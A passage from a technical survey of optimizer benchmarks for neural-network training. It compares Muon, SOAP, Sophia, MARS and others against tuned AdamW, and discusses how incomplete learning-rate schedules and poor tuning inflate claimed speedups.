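LARS and LAMB became popular in prominent benchmarks and software libraries, but Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) noted in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* that nobody had compared them fairly with standard optimizers. When they did so, Nesterov momentum and Adam matched or exceeded the results of LARS and LAMB at the same large batch sizes. Those results therefore didn't require the layer-by-layer rescaling that LARS and LAMB use. The success of LARS and LAMB was not evidence that they improved on a well-tuned standard method, but they did train well at large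 batch sizes, so anyone who already had good settings for them had no urgent reason to switch.

### Objections to these comparisons

Schmidt and colleagues left out both Transformers and ImageNet, and their slowest problem took about five and a half hours on an old graphics card. They acknowledged that larger models might behave differently, but testing so many combinations on them would have taken too much computation. They also compared final accuracy after a fixed amount of training, so a variant that reached Adam's final accuracy in half the time would have appeared to tie with it. Their results therefore provide little evidence about speedups, unlike those of the later AlgoPerf contest.

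Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?*, objected to random search because it runs every bad setting to the end, whereas a person who sees the loss shoot up will stop the run and try something else. If 15 of 20 trials fail visibly within the first 5 percent of training, stopping them early reduces the computation from 20 full runs to the equivalent of 5.75. Random search therefore exaggerates the disadvantage of an optimizer with many bad settings if those settings fail quickly.

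The team used Hyperband instead, which starts many trials, stops the weakest early and gives the rest more training. In a small study where people searched for the best of ten learning rates for SGD, Hyperband matched their progress more closely than random search did. The team then compared seven optimizers. Besides those already described, these included Yogi, which limits how fast v can change, and Lookahead, which regularly pulls the weights back toward a slower-moving copy.

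The table shows three of their tasks: CIFAR-100, a graph-labeling task called PPI, and MRPC, in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each score is an average, taken over the whole search, of the best result found so far, with more weight on the early part. The first number comes from tuning only the learning rate, and the second from tuning every hyperparameter.

| Optimizer | CIFAR-100 | PPI | MRPC |
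|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 66.9 / 67.4 | 76.8 / 94.6 | 69.9 / 71.5 |
| Adam | 65.9 / 67.6 | 95.1 / 92.6 | 84.9 / 85.2 |
| RAdam | 66.4 / 66.9 | 94.1 / 93.1 | 85.4 / 84.3 |
| Yogi | 67.4 / 67.7 | 93.4 / 88.9 | 70.2 / 68.4 |
| LARS | 67.5 / 67.8 | 93.8 / 96.3 | 70.0 / 77.4 |
| LAMB | 65.1 / 65.6 | 87.8 / 93.2 | 82.2 / 84.7 |
| Lookahead | 65.6 / 66.5 | 94.7 / 94.3 | 73.0 / 79.1 |

When Xiong and colleagues tuned everything, SGD went from 18 points behind Adam to 2 points ahead on PPI, but did slightly worse relative to Adam on CIFAR-100. With Hyperband, SGD was about as efficient as Adam on images, so the large advantage that Teja S and colleagues found for Adam may come partly from their use of random search. Even with the better search method, Xiong and colleagues found no strong evidence that any of the newer optimizers consistently beat Adam.

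They also reported that the adaptive methods usually scored within 1 percent of the best, but MRPC, the task on which they fine-tuned a Transformer, was an exception. Yogi scored about 15 points below Adam on it, and Lookahead also did much worse. SGD stayed at least 13 points behind Adam however they tuned it. The choice of optimizer may therefore matter more for Transformers than the comparisons on small image models suggest.

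Ease of tuning can also be a benefit. Teja S and colleagues argued that Adam is valuable mainly because users can find good settings for it quickly, even when a carefully tuned SGD would do slightly better. If each tuning run uses a tenth as much compute as the final run, a method that needs 5 tuning runs instead of 20 cuts total compute from 3 times that of the final run to 1.5 times, even if both methods reach the same loss.

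Saving on tuning matters less to someone who can reuse the same settings. Xiong and colleagues considered a company that retrains a model every week with new data. They tuned each optimizer on 30 percent of a dataset, then trained on all the data with the same settings. Again, no optimizer was best on every task.

*Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (2026) proposes a warmup that adjusts itself during training, unlike RAdam's fixed schedule. On a language model with 210 million parameters, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned warmup length. It would mainly save trial runs for someone who would otherwise have tuned the warmup.

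## Claimed speedups over AdamW in language-model pretraining

The inventors of newer optimizers for language-model pretraining have claimed much larger gains than those in the last section, which mostly covered small models and close relatives of Adam. Wen and colleagues list claimed speedups over AdamW of 1.4 times for SOAP, 2 times for Sophia, MARS, Muon and five others, and 3 times for DION. A real twofold speedup would be valuable, since pretraining made up more than 95 percent of the training cost of the large model DeepSeek-V3. But when Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW as thoroughly as ten of its rivals, including SOAP, Sophia, MARS and Muon, they measured no speedup above 1.4 times. Researchers still disagree about whether that smaller gain holds in larger models.

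Sophia and MARS treat each weight separately, as Adam does, while SOAP and Muon are matrix-based. Sophia divides the averaged gradient by an estimate of the loss's curvature instead of √v, and caps the size of each step. MARS adds to each gradient a multiple of its change since the previous step, then proceeds like Adam. The added term is meant to cancel some of the noise between batches.

### How Muon orthogonalizes a step

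A weight matrix W turns a layer's input vector into an output vector. Its momentum M is a matrix of the same shape, and like any matrix it can be factored as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, the factors by which M stretches each direction. Muon keeps the directions but sets every singular value to 1. This gives O = U Vᵀ, the orthogonal matrix nearest to M, and the weights move along O instead of M.

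For example, a momentum matrix with rows (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) stretches the direction (1, 1) by 2 and the direction (1, −1) by only 0.2. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its absolute value, which gives a matrix of four ones. That matrix has singular values of 2 and 0, so the update contains nothing in the weaker direction. Muon's update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which moves the weights equally far in both directions.

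Factoring every matrix at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates O. It divides M by its overall length to get X, then repeats this update (a Newton–Schulz iteration) five times:

X ← 3.4445 · X − 4.7750 · (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 · (XXᵀ)²X

Each round leaves the directions alone and turns a singular value σ into 3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵. In the example, the singular values start at 0.995 and 0.0995 and end at 0.70 and 0.71. They are not exactly 1, but they are nearly equal, and the learning rate can correct the overall size. The final update is

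W ← W − η · s · X − η · λ · W

where s is a scaling factor that depends on the shape of the matrix. Muon handles only the matrices inside the Transformer blocks, and AdamW trains the rest, such as the embeddings.

Muon's extra arithmetic is usually small. For an n-by-n matrix, each round of orthogonalization takes three matrix multiplications of 2n³ operations, so five rounds take 30n³. Training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes about 6n²B, so the overhead is 5n/B. Muon adds about half a percent at a width of 4,096 with 4 million tokens per batch, but about 26 percent at a width of 512 with 10,000 tokens.

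SOAP uses more of the gradient's history. It keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the gradient matrix, to record how the rows vary with one another and how the columns do. It uses these averages to compute two rotations, applies Adam to the rotated gradient and rotates the result back. Without the rotations, it would be Adam. SOAP grew out of an older method, Shampoo. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) points out that Shampoo without its running averages produces exactly Muon's U Vᵀ. SOAP needs much more memory than AdamW, while Muon needs less than AdamW because it does not store v.

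### Ten rivals against a tuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues released their benchmark in September 2025 and revised it in October 2026. They trained models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters at Chinchilla ratios from 1 to 8, and compared the final loss. They tuned each optimizer one hyperparameter at a time, trying a grid of values while holding the others fixed, and accepted a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until nothing improved.

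They ran this full search in six settings for each optimizer. In six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with model size or data. A full search for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they fitted a formula to the best values from the twelve smaller settings and used it to predict the best values at that size.

The hyperparameter search explains much of the difference from the published claims, since just retuning the learning rate in the widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. Giving Lion and AdamW the same settings would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, which uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, and about 0.1 for AdamW. A single poor setting can also outweigh the benefit of a better optimizer. On the 130-million-parameter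 model, doubling AdamW's batch size raised its loss by 0.082, which is more than Muon's 0.065 lead over the tuned AdamW.

The speedup claimed for Sophia failed to replicate because its inventors' code did not fully shuffle the training data. They had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but according to Wen and colleagues, the best rate was much lower in that code than with properly shuffled data. In Wen and colleagues' own setup, Sophia was slightly worse than AdamW in the smallest runs and slightly better in larger ones, with no significant speedup below half a billion parameters.

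The matrix-based optimizers did give real gains. The table shows the final losses for two model sizes.

| Parameters and Chinchilla ratio | AdamW | MARS | SOAP | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million, 1× | 3.529 | 3.537 | 3.487 | 3.464 |
| 130 million, 8× | 3.262 | 3.247 | 3.240 | 3.240 |
| 520 million, 1× | 3.110 | 3.101 | 3.079 | 3.073 |
| 520 million, 8× | 2.913 | 2.906 | 2.899 | 2.900 |

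For models below about half a billion parameters, matrix-based methods were typically 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while methods that scale each parameter's update separately averaged less than 1.2 times. Muon was the best choice for shorter training runs. SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based method, caught up with Muon at 8 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and SOAP was ahead at 16 times.

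The leads in loss are much smaller at a ratio of 8, but AdamW's curve is also flatter there. Fitting a power law to AdamW's four losses at 520 million parameters gives Muon a speedup of about 1.3 at both ratios. The estimate at a ratio of 8 is sensitive to noise, since a random error of 0.005 in the loss would shift it by more than 0.1.

### The drop to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters

The matrix-based methods' speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times on the smallest model to about 1.1 times on the largest. On the largest model, Muon and SOAP were no longer significantly faster than NAdamW, which is AdamW with Nesterov momentum. After training on 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 percent on ten downstream tests and the Muon model averaged 66.98 percent, so Muon's lower loss brought no visible benefit on these tests.

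Wen and colleagues fitted a loss curve to each optimizer and extrapolated to larger models. They report that at 7 billion parameters and a Chinchilla ratio of 1, Muon would end with a higher loss than AdamW. The predicted losses are 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW, a gap of 0.002. The curves' typical errors on the runs used to fit them are larger than that, at 0.005 for Muon and 0.003 for AdamW, so the extrapolation gives little reason to expect Muon to do worse than AdamW at that size.

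The result at 1.2 billion parameters is more reliable because the team trained those models, but it still depends on predicted hyperparameters. When the team checked the predictions with a full search at that size, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found. They did this only for AdamW at a Chinchilla ratio of 1, so Muon's predicted settings could have been further from the best.

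### AdEMAMix and MARS ahead of Muon

At about the same time, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) reached a different ranking in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 hours of processor time. AdEMAMix and MARS were the best optimizers on their largest ordinary model, which had 720 million parameters.

AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to Adam:

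w ← w − η · (m + α · m_slow) / (√v + ε)

For longer runs, Semenov and colleagues raised the slow average's decay constant from 0.999 to 0.9999, which extended its memory to about 10,000 steps. They tuned each method near a Chinchilla ratio of 1 and usually kept those settings for longer runs, but they retuned the 124-million-parameter models for 16.8 billion tokens.

Wen and colleagues offered two explanations for the disagreement, the first of which is batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of about 0.02 and 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Gradients from small batches are noisier, which favors AdEMAMix and MARS because both reduce noise. Larger batches have less noise to remove, so Muon's advantage should show. The batch sizes may differ because of hardware, since the 128 chips that Wen and colleagues used work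 efficiently only with large batches, while a few graphics cards can run well with small ones.

This explanation is plausible for AdEMAMix but doesn't fit MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. It ranked second with batches of 262,000 tokens, and it beat Muon on the 720-million-parameter model with batches of a million tokens.

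Wen and colleagues blamed poor tuning for the result on that larger model. Their own searches at 520 million parameters generally favored learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008, but Semenov and colleagues had used 0.001 to 0.002, which they carried over from smaller models and did not retune for some optimizers. Wen and colleagues also tuned Muon's learning rates for matrices and embeddings separately, which lowered Muon's loss.

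Weight decay probably mattered too. Semenov and colleagues tested both the original Muon and D-Muon, which applies weight decay to all the weights, and D-Muon did much better at every size. Judging by the settings they list, they tuned a separate matrix learning rate only for the original. If so, neither version combined weight decay with separately tuned learning rates, as Wen and colleagues' Muon did.

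These are good reasons to doubt that MARS is better than a fully tuned Muon, but they don't prove that it is worse. The best learning rate depends on the batch size, the data and the architecture, so a higher learning rate in one setup doesn't show that a lower one was wrong in another. The reply is even weaker against AdEMAMix, which was not among the ten alternatives to AdamW that Wen and colleagues tested.

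### The twofold claim from Moonshot

The best-known claim for Muon comes from Moonshot AI's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), which reported that Muon was about twice as computationally efficient as AdamW. The researchers adapted Muon to large models by adding weight decay and rescaling each matrix's update so that its typical entry was as large as in an AdamW update. With this version, they then trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model with 3 billion parameters active per token, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

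Rescaling the updates lets users reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay, which saves tuning but weakens the comparison with AdamW. Wen and colleagues objected that settings shared between optimizers may suit the new method better than AdamW. They also noted that Moonshot's scaling study covered only a Chinchilla ratio of 1 and drew some of its evidence from checkpoints partway through training.

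Later studies report both large and small speedups. *Muon* (2025), a study of models with expert layers, found that Muon reached a given loss with 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's computation. That study adapted AdamW's settings for Muon with the same rescaling as the original study, so it may share the original's bias. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) tested models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW, a speedup of 1.11 to 1.18 times. The advantage stayed the same or grew with larger batches.

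### A steady 1.4 under different scaling rules

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues at New York University (2025; not the Qiu team that tested gated attention) proposed that the gain shrinks because larger models are trained with the wrong settings. A full search on a very large model takes too much compute, so researchers tune a small model and use a rule to adjust its settings for the larger one. A rule that works for AdamW can be wrong for Muon.

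In a layer with n inputs and n outputs, where each input entry has a size of about 1, an Adam step with learning rate η changes every weight by about η. These changes tend to line up with the input, so each output entry moves by about n·η. Doubling the width doubles this movement, so the learning rate has to scale as 1/n. Muon's update has singular values near 1, so it can't lengthen a vector much, and the output entries move by about η at any width. Its learning rate should therefore stay constant as the width changes. Scaling it by 1/n, as with Adam, will make the steps too small in wide models.

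Weight decay needs a different adjustment as the model's width n grows. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction η·λ, the learning rate times the weight-decay coefficient. Qiu and colleagues found that the best fraction falls roughly as 1/n for all the optimizers they tested. With AdamW, this happens automatically if η falls as 1/n and λ stays fixed. With Muon, η stays fixed, so λ has to fall instead. If a user triples the width from 512 to 1,536 without changing λ, Muon's weight decay becomes about three times too strong.

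To test these rules, the team tuned AdamW and three matrix-based methods (Muon, SOAP and Shampoo) on a model with 190 million parameters, then used the rules to scale the settings for models of up to 1.4 billion. The matrix-based methods all stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. With the learning rate and weight decay unchanged, the speedups vanished quickly as the models grew. When the team scaled both settings as 1/n for Muon, a rule that works for AdamW, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 at the largest size, close to the figure Wen and colleagues had reported.

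Qiu and colleagues also varied the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models by a factor of two in each direction. None of the four optimizers improved, so the baseline doesn't appear to have been badly tuned. They regard their speedup as a lower bound because the batches were small, about 0.13 million tokens, and matrix-based methods do better with larger ones. However, the speedup doesn't account for the computation inside the optimizer.

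| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ordinary model | 1.2 billion | 720 million | 1.4 billion |
| Tokens per batch | At least 0.4 million | 0.016 to 2 million | 0.13 million |
| Chinchilla ratio at that size | 1 to 8 | About 0.6 to 3.3 | 1 |
| Settings at that size | Predicted from twelve smaller settings | Tuned near a ratio of 1, guided by smaller models | Scaled by a rule from the smallest model |
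| Result for Muon | 1.1 times AdamW's speed | Behind AdEMAMix and MARS | 1.4 times AdamW's efficiency |

Wen and colleagues searched for Muon's hyperparameters separately at 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, so poor hyperparameter scaling can't easily explain the decline they found among those sizes. Poor scaling could explain part of the further drop at 1.2 billion. For Muon, the researchers adjusted only the learning rate as models grew, because a single value of each other hyperparameter had come within 0.0064 of the best loss in all six original settings.

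That tolerance matters little for a small model but more at 1.2 billion parameters and a Chinchilla ratio of 8. At that scale, a loss difference of 0.0064 on the AdamW curve corresponds to a speedup of about 1.13×, which is as large as Muon's remaining advantage. A slightly wrong weight decay could therefore have hidden about half of Muon's true gain.

The evidence for a steady gain is also limited to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters trained at a Chinchilla ratio of 1, while developers commonly train far longer. Qiu and colleagues warn that their learning-rate rule may need a correction if the width grows more than tenfold. In another group's earlier experiments with Adam, the same kind of rule gave considerably too high learning rates.

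### Fixing the size of the weights

In a follow-up in June 2026, Wen and colleagues found a way to keep more of the gain. Their method, Hyperball, can be added to any optimizer. It holds the length of each weight matrix at its starting value R, and makes each step a fixed fraction of that length:

W ← R · N(W − η · R · N(u))

Here u is the step that the original optimizer would take, and N rescales a matrix to length 1. Without this constraint, weight decay controls the length of the weights indirectly. In a layer followed by normalization, multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the output, so only their direction matters. The longer the weights are, the less each step changes their direction, so weight decay helps determine how fast the direction changes.

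At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay was again only about 10 percent faster than AdamW. With Hyperball it was 20 to 30 percent faster, and the lead grew with longer training. This supports the view that part of the shrinkage in Muon's speedup comes from badly controlled weight decay. However, Hyperball also improves Adam, so comparing Muon with Hyperball to ordinary AdamW measures the combined effect of both changes rather than of Muon alone.

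Hyperball also makes settings easier to reuse on other models. As the depth of a narrow model varied from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 4 for ordinary Muon and 3 for AdamW, but only 1.4 with Hyperball.

On an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The team chose the settings for both runs by hand. On the AdamW curve from the earlier benchmark, that gap would be a speedup of more than 2x at that size. This is far more than the gain at 1.2 billion parameters, so a poorly tuned AdamW baseline seems likely to be part of the explanation, though the curve also comes from different data.

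### Muon in large models

Several developers have adopted Muon anyway. Moonshot used a variant for Kimi K2, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. These models show that Muon works at large scale, but not how much faster it is than AdamW, because they weren't also trained with AdamW for comparison.

In the largest direct comparison, Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with 8 to 72 billion parameters on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, and Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. As batches grew to as many as 100 million tokens, AdamW got worse while Muon and SOAP continued to perform well. After the team fixed an instability that caused sudden jumps in the loss, a modified SOAP performed slightly better than Muon.

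This is the best evidence against the prediction that AdamW would overtake Muon at 7 billion parameters. The size of Muon's advantage is less certain, because the team transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the size of their updates, a rule that Qiu and colleagues consider wrong for Muon. The large-batch result also resembles the earlier claimed advantage of LARS and LAMB, which disappeared when Nado and colleagues tuned the standard optimizers properly. AdamW might likewise close some of the gap if someone tuned it separately for each batch size.

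Muon's advantage over AdamW also depends on whether training is measured by data or by time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two on two small language models and two image classifiers. Muon won every comparison with equal data, but AdamW won on measured time for the language models, because Muon's standard implementation spent more than half of the training time in the optimizer. Muon was also harder to tune. With one randomly chosen setting, its validation result averaged 13.7 percent worse than the best available, compared with 7.5 percent for AdamW. The time penalty should matter less for large models with large batches, if engineers can spread the matrix calculations efficiently over many processors.

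Studies disagree about whether models pretrained with Muon or AdamW perform better after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that AdamW models did better once the amount of pretraining data was large enough, and that larger models reached this point at lower Chinchilla ratios. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reported better results with Muon for a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a ratio of 8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Muon model scored 30.8 or 33.8 percent, depending on the optimizer used for fine-tuning, and the AdamW model scored 27.8 or 26.4. Muon also led on two programming tests. The reversal might appear only with more pretraining data than that, or it might depend on the fine-tuning method.

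### How to tell a shrinking gain from a mis-scaled one

A few runs of each method could show whether the speedup over AdamW is closer to 1.1 or 1.4. On the AdamW curve for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, a speedup of 1.1 corresponds to a loss 0.009 below AdamW's, and a speedup of 1.4 to a loss 0.031 below. The difference of 0.022 is several times the usual seed noise.

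The test needing the least compute would repeat the 1.2-billion-parameter runs of Wen and colleagues with Muon's weight decay reduced in proportion to the width and its learning rate retuned to match. If the speedup rose to about 1.4, poor hyperparameter scaling would explain the drop. If it stayed near 1.1 even after a direct search over both settings, the drop would be real, at least with that data and batch size. The converse test would apply Qiu and colleagues' scaling rules at a Chinchilla ratio of 8 and with batches of half a million tokens or more.

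A test at one size can't establish a trend, so someone would also have to tune both optimizers directly at perhaps 3 and 8 billion parameters. Either both or neither would have to use Hyperball, so that the length of the weights is controlled in the same way. Until then, a speedup of 1.1 to 1.4 times is a reasonable estimate at around a billion parameters, and comparisons that tuned AdamW separately give little support to the claim of a steady twofold speedup.

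## Efficiency methods whose lead disappears by the end of training

Some methods are meant to speed up training by leaving out part of the work, for example by training fewer layers at first or skipping examples the model would learn little from. Papers proposing these methods often include a plot in which the new method's loss stays below the baseline's for most of the run. This lead can disappear by the end because loss drops as the learning rate decays, and the two runs may be at different stages of their decay when compared partway through training.

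### Leading for most of a run and still losing

Suppose that a baseline's loss after t hours of a 24-hour run is

L = 2 + 1/√t + 0.1 · r

where r is the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak. The middle term shrinks as the model learns, and the last term is the extra loss from the fluctuations that a high learning rate causes. The baseline keeps its learning rate constant for 20 hours and then lowers it steadily to zero. A new method learns 10 percent more slowly, so its middle term is 1/√(0.9t), but it lowers its learning rate steadily from the start.

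| Hour | Baseline loss | New method's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.389 | 2.354 |
| 18 | 2.336 | 2.273 |
| 20 | 2.324 | 2.252 |
| 22 | 2.263 | 2.233 |
| 24 | 2.204 | 2.215 |

The new method leads by as much as 0.07 from the sixth hour until about half an hour before training ends, but finishes 0.011 behind.

A difference in loss partway through training can disappear by the end. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared three learning rate schedules, including warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which keeps the learning rate constant after a short warmup and lowers it only near the end. The WSD run had a higher loss during its constant phase, then improved rapidly, and all three runs ended at essentially the same loss. Wen and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of optimizers often changed during training.

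The same problem can arise when both methods follow the same schedule. Suppose each trains for 100,000 steps while its learning rate falls steadily to zero, and both learn equally fast per hour, but each of the new method's steps takes less time, so it finishes in 18 hours instead of 24. By the formula above, the new method ends with a loss of 2.236. At 18 hours the baseline still has a quarter of its peak learning rate and a loss of 2.261, and it doesn't reach 2.236 until about 20.5 hours. The new method therefore looks 14 percent faster, although the two would have tied if the baseline's schedule had also ended at 18 hours.

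### Six methods retested with complete schedules

In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) found this kind of unfair comparison in the original papers on four of the six methods they retested: layer stacking, layer dropping, selective backprop and the optimizer Sophia. To avoid it, they gave every method the same time budget, decayed the learning rate fully within that budget, and compared only the final models.

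"No Train No Gain" measures the training budget in "reference system time", the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step on one chosen machine. If a step takes 0.2 seconds on that machine, a 24-hour budget allows 432,000 steps on any hardware. The paper uses this measure because a count of arithmetic operations leaves out delays such as memory access, and raw clock time varies even on the same hardware.

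| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Layer stacking | Starts with a quarter of the layers and doubles the depth twice by copying them |
| Layer dropping | Skips random blocks, more often late in training and late in the network |
| Selective backprop | Computes the loss on many examples and trains mostly on those with the highest |
| RHO loss | Trains on examples whose loss is much higher than a second model's loss on them |

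RHO loss is meant to fix a weakness of selective backprop, which favors examples with a high loss. An example may have a high loss only because it is noise, and the model learns nothing useful from it. A second model, trained on separate text, will also have a high loss on noise, so subtracting its loss from the main model's helps pick out the examples that the main model can still learn from.

The other two methods were Sophia and Lion. Kaddour and colleagues tested them and the layer methods on T5 and on a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, an encoder-only Transformer that learns to fill in masked words. They tested the two batch-selection methods only on BERT. The table shows each method's score minus the baseline's, in points, after 6, 12 and 24 hours, averaged over three seeds. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tests, and SNI is a set of tasks with written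 instructions.

| Method | BERT, GLUE | BERT, SuperGLUE | T5, SNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer stacking | −0.3 / +0.6 / +1.1 | +0.8 / −0.6 / +0.1 | +4.7 / +0.9 / −0.6 |
| Layer dropping | −0.3 / +0.3 / +0.3 | +0.8 / 0.0 / −0.2 | −2.7 / −3.9 / −1.5 |
| Selective backprop | −1.8 / −1.2 / −0.4 | −0.4 / +0.6 / −0.1 | not run |
| RHO loss | −1.4 / −1.3 / −0.5 | −0.2 / −0.7 / +0.1 | not run |
| Lion | −15.0 / −5.8 / −6.5 | −1.5 / −0.4 / −0.7 | −13.4 / −7.6 / −5.8 |
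| Sophia | −3.1 / −6.7 / −5.6 | +0.4 / −0.1 / −0.4 | −7.5 / −6.8 / −5.4 |

Layer stacking did best and was the only method that consistently beat the baseline's training loss, though the gap had almost closed at 24 hours. On T5, it scored 38.9 with a 6-hour budget, above the baseline's 38.3 with 12 hours, so it saved at least half the training time on short runs. With 24 hours, it scored 38.9 again, while the baseline reached 39.5. The learning rate decayed fully in every run, so an unfinished schedule can't explain this reversal. More likely, the compute saved by training a shallow network early on matters less when the budget is larger.

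Kaddour and colleagues concluded that no method improved downstream performance at 24 hours, but layer stacking may well have improved GLUE scores. It scored 79.4, and its lead of 1.1 points over the main baseline is within the noise, since that baseline's standard deviation was also 1.1. However, a second set of baseline runs, which used a different number format and had nearly identical training curves, averaged 77.9 with a standard deviation of only 0.3.

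Layer dropping probably helped in the original experiments because it reduced overfitting to repeated text. Those experiments made 186 passes through the dataset, compared with 40 in the original BERT work, and a model that sees the same text so often can memorize it. When Kaddour and colleagues made about 180 passes through a small dataset, layer dropping kept the validation loss from rising. Their main experiments repeated no text, so there was no overfitting to prevent.

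The batch-selection methods process examples that they then discard. To see whether this extra computation explained their failure, the team ran a 12-hour test that didn't count it. Selective backprop still had a slightly higher validation loss than the baseline (2.23 against 2.21). RHO loss had a slightly lower validation loss (2.19) but scored 0.6 points below the baseline on GLUE. Counting the selection time, RHO loss would have taken about 5.3 times as long because of its larger candidate pool.

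The results for Lion and Sophia are harder to interpret. Both roughly matched the baseline on SuperGLUE but were more than 5 points behind on GLUE at 24 hours, although Kaddour and colleagues write that both performed about as well as the baseline on BERT's downstream tests. Poor tuning may explain part of Lion's deficit. Its best learning rate and weight decay on BERT were the largest values the team tried, so larger ones might have worked better. In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, Lion's best weight decay was about six times as large. Kaddour and colleagues found no speedup from Sophia even when they ignored the computation needed to estimate curvature, which is consistent with the later failure to replicate its claimed twofold speedup.

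The experiments trained models for at most one day on a single processor, so the results may not apply to much longer runs. The 24-hour BERT models were still reasonably well trained, since they scored within about 3 points of the original BERT on GLUE.

### What helped on one GPU in one day

The BERT baseline in that retest was hard to beat partly because it used a recipe designed for small compute budgets. In *Cramming*, Geiping and Goldstein (2022) had asked how good a BERT-like model could become in one day on a single graphics card (GPU). They tried many published architecture changes, and nearly all the models ended with a loss of about 1.9.

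"Cramming: Training a Language Model on a Single GPU in One Day" found that progress per token depended almost entirely on the size of the model, not its type. Smaller models processed more tokens in a day but learned less from each, and the two effects largely canceled. The Funnel Transformer, deep and narrow networks, and removing feed-forward layers brought no improvement. Rotary encoding helped slightly, but it slowed training enough to cancel the benefit. RMSNorm, which had given a small gain in the 2021 comparison of Transformer variants, gave none.

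The useful architectural changes mostly made each step faster or training more stable without changing the model's size much. Removing the bias terms (constants added after each matrix multiplication) saved time without reducing quality. Normalizing before each part of the block allowed a higher learning rate, and a gated linear unit helped a little. Geiping and Goldstein also turned off dropout, increased the batch size during training, and raised the learning rate to a peak before lowering it to zero by the end of the day-long run.

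Dropping C4 passages that the tokenizer compressed badly, such as leftover web code, also raised accuracy from 79.1 to 79.9 percent on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Sorting the remaining passages so that those made of common tokens came first raised it to 81.4 percent.

| Version trained for one day on an A6000 card | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Full modified recipe | 78.6 |
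| With BERT's original data | 77.3 |
| With only minimal changes to BERT's training settings | 78.1 |
| With only minimal changes to BERT's architecture | 76.7 |
| With BERT's original training settings | 50.2 |
| BERT's original recipe, stopped when the day ended | 52.2 |

The fully trained BERT scores 80.9 in the same evaluation. BERT's original recipe, cut off after a day, scores far below the modified recipe, but a few basic corrections to the training settings close nearly all of the part of the gap that those settings cause. A method that beat the cut-off version by 20 points could therefore still be worse than an ordinary model with a schedule that fits the budget. The modified recipe also held up in longer training, reaching 79.8 with 16 times the compute, or 80.6 without gradient clipping.

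### Later claims of a lasting gain from layer growth

Layer stacking has since produced better results on larger models. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a quarter of the target depth on 10 billion tokens, then stacked four copies of it and continued training. At 7 billion parameters, the stacked model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that ordinary training reached with 300 billion, a speedup of about 1.55. Their compute comparisons included the compute used to train the small model.

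Du and colleagues knew of the retest by Kaddour and colleagues, so they also trained a 410-million-parameter model for 750 billion tokens, nearly 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The speedup fell from 1.53 at 400 billion tokens to 1.31 at 700 billion, which is still useful. They extrapolate that it would persist beyond 8 trillion tokens, but that is more than ten times the length of the run.

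The method also differs from the one tested in 2023. Du and colleagues stacked the layers all at once, which in their experiments gave 2.4 points higher accuracy than doubling the depth twice. However, they set long cosine schedules and stopped training when other jobs needed the machines, so the learning rates had not finished decaying. This affected both methods, but nobody knows how much of the lead a complete decay would have removed.

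Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, made a bolder claim and used complete WSD schedules. In one experiment, a model with no Transformer layers at all, only the embedding and output parts, trained for 80 percent of the steps. It then grew to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters. If cost is proportional to the number of parameters, the compute relative to an ordinary run is

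(0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 7) / 7 ≈ 0.22

where 0.15 is the small model's size in billions of parameters. The final loss was within 0.2 percent of the ordinary model's, for a saving of about 4.6 times. The same formula gives a saving of only 2.2 times for a 124-million-parameter model, because the embeddings make up nearly a third of it.
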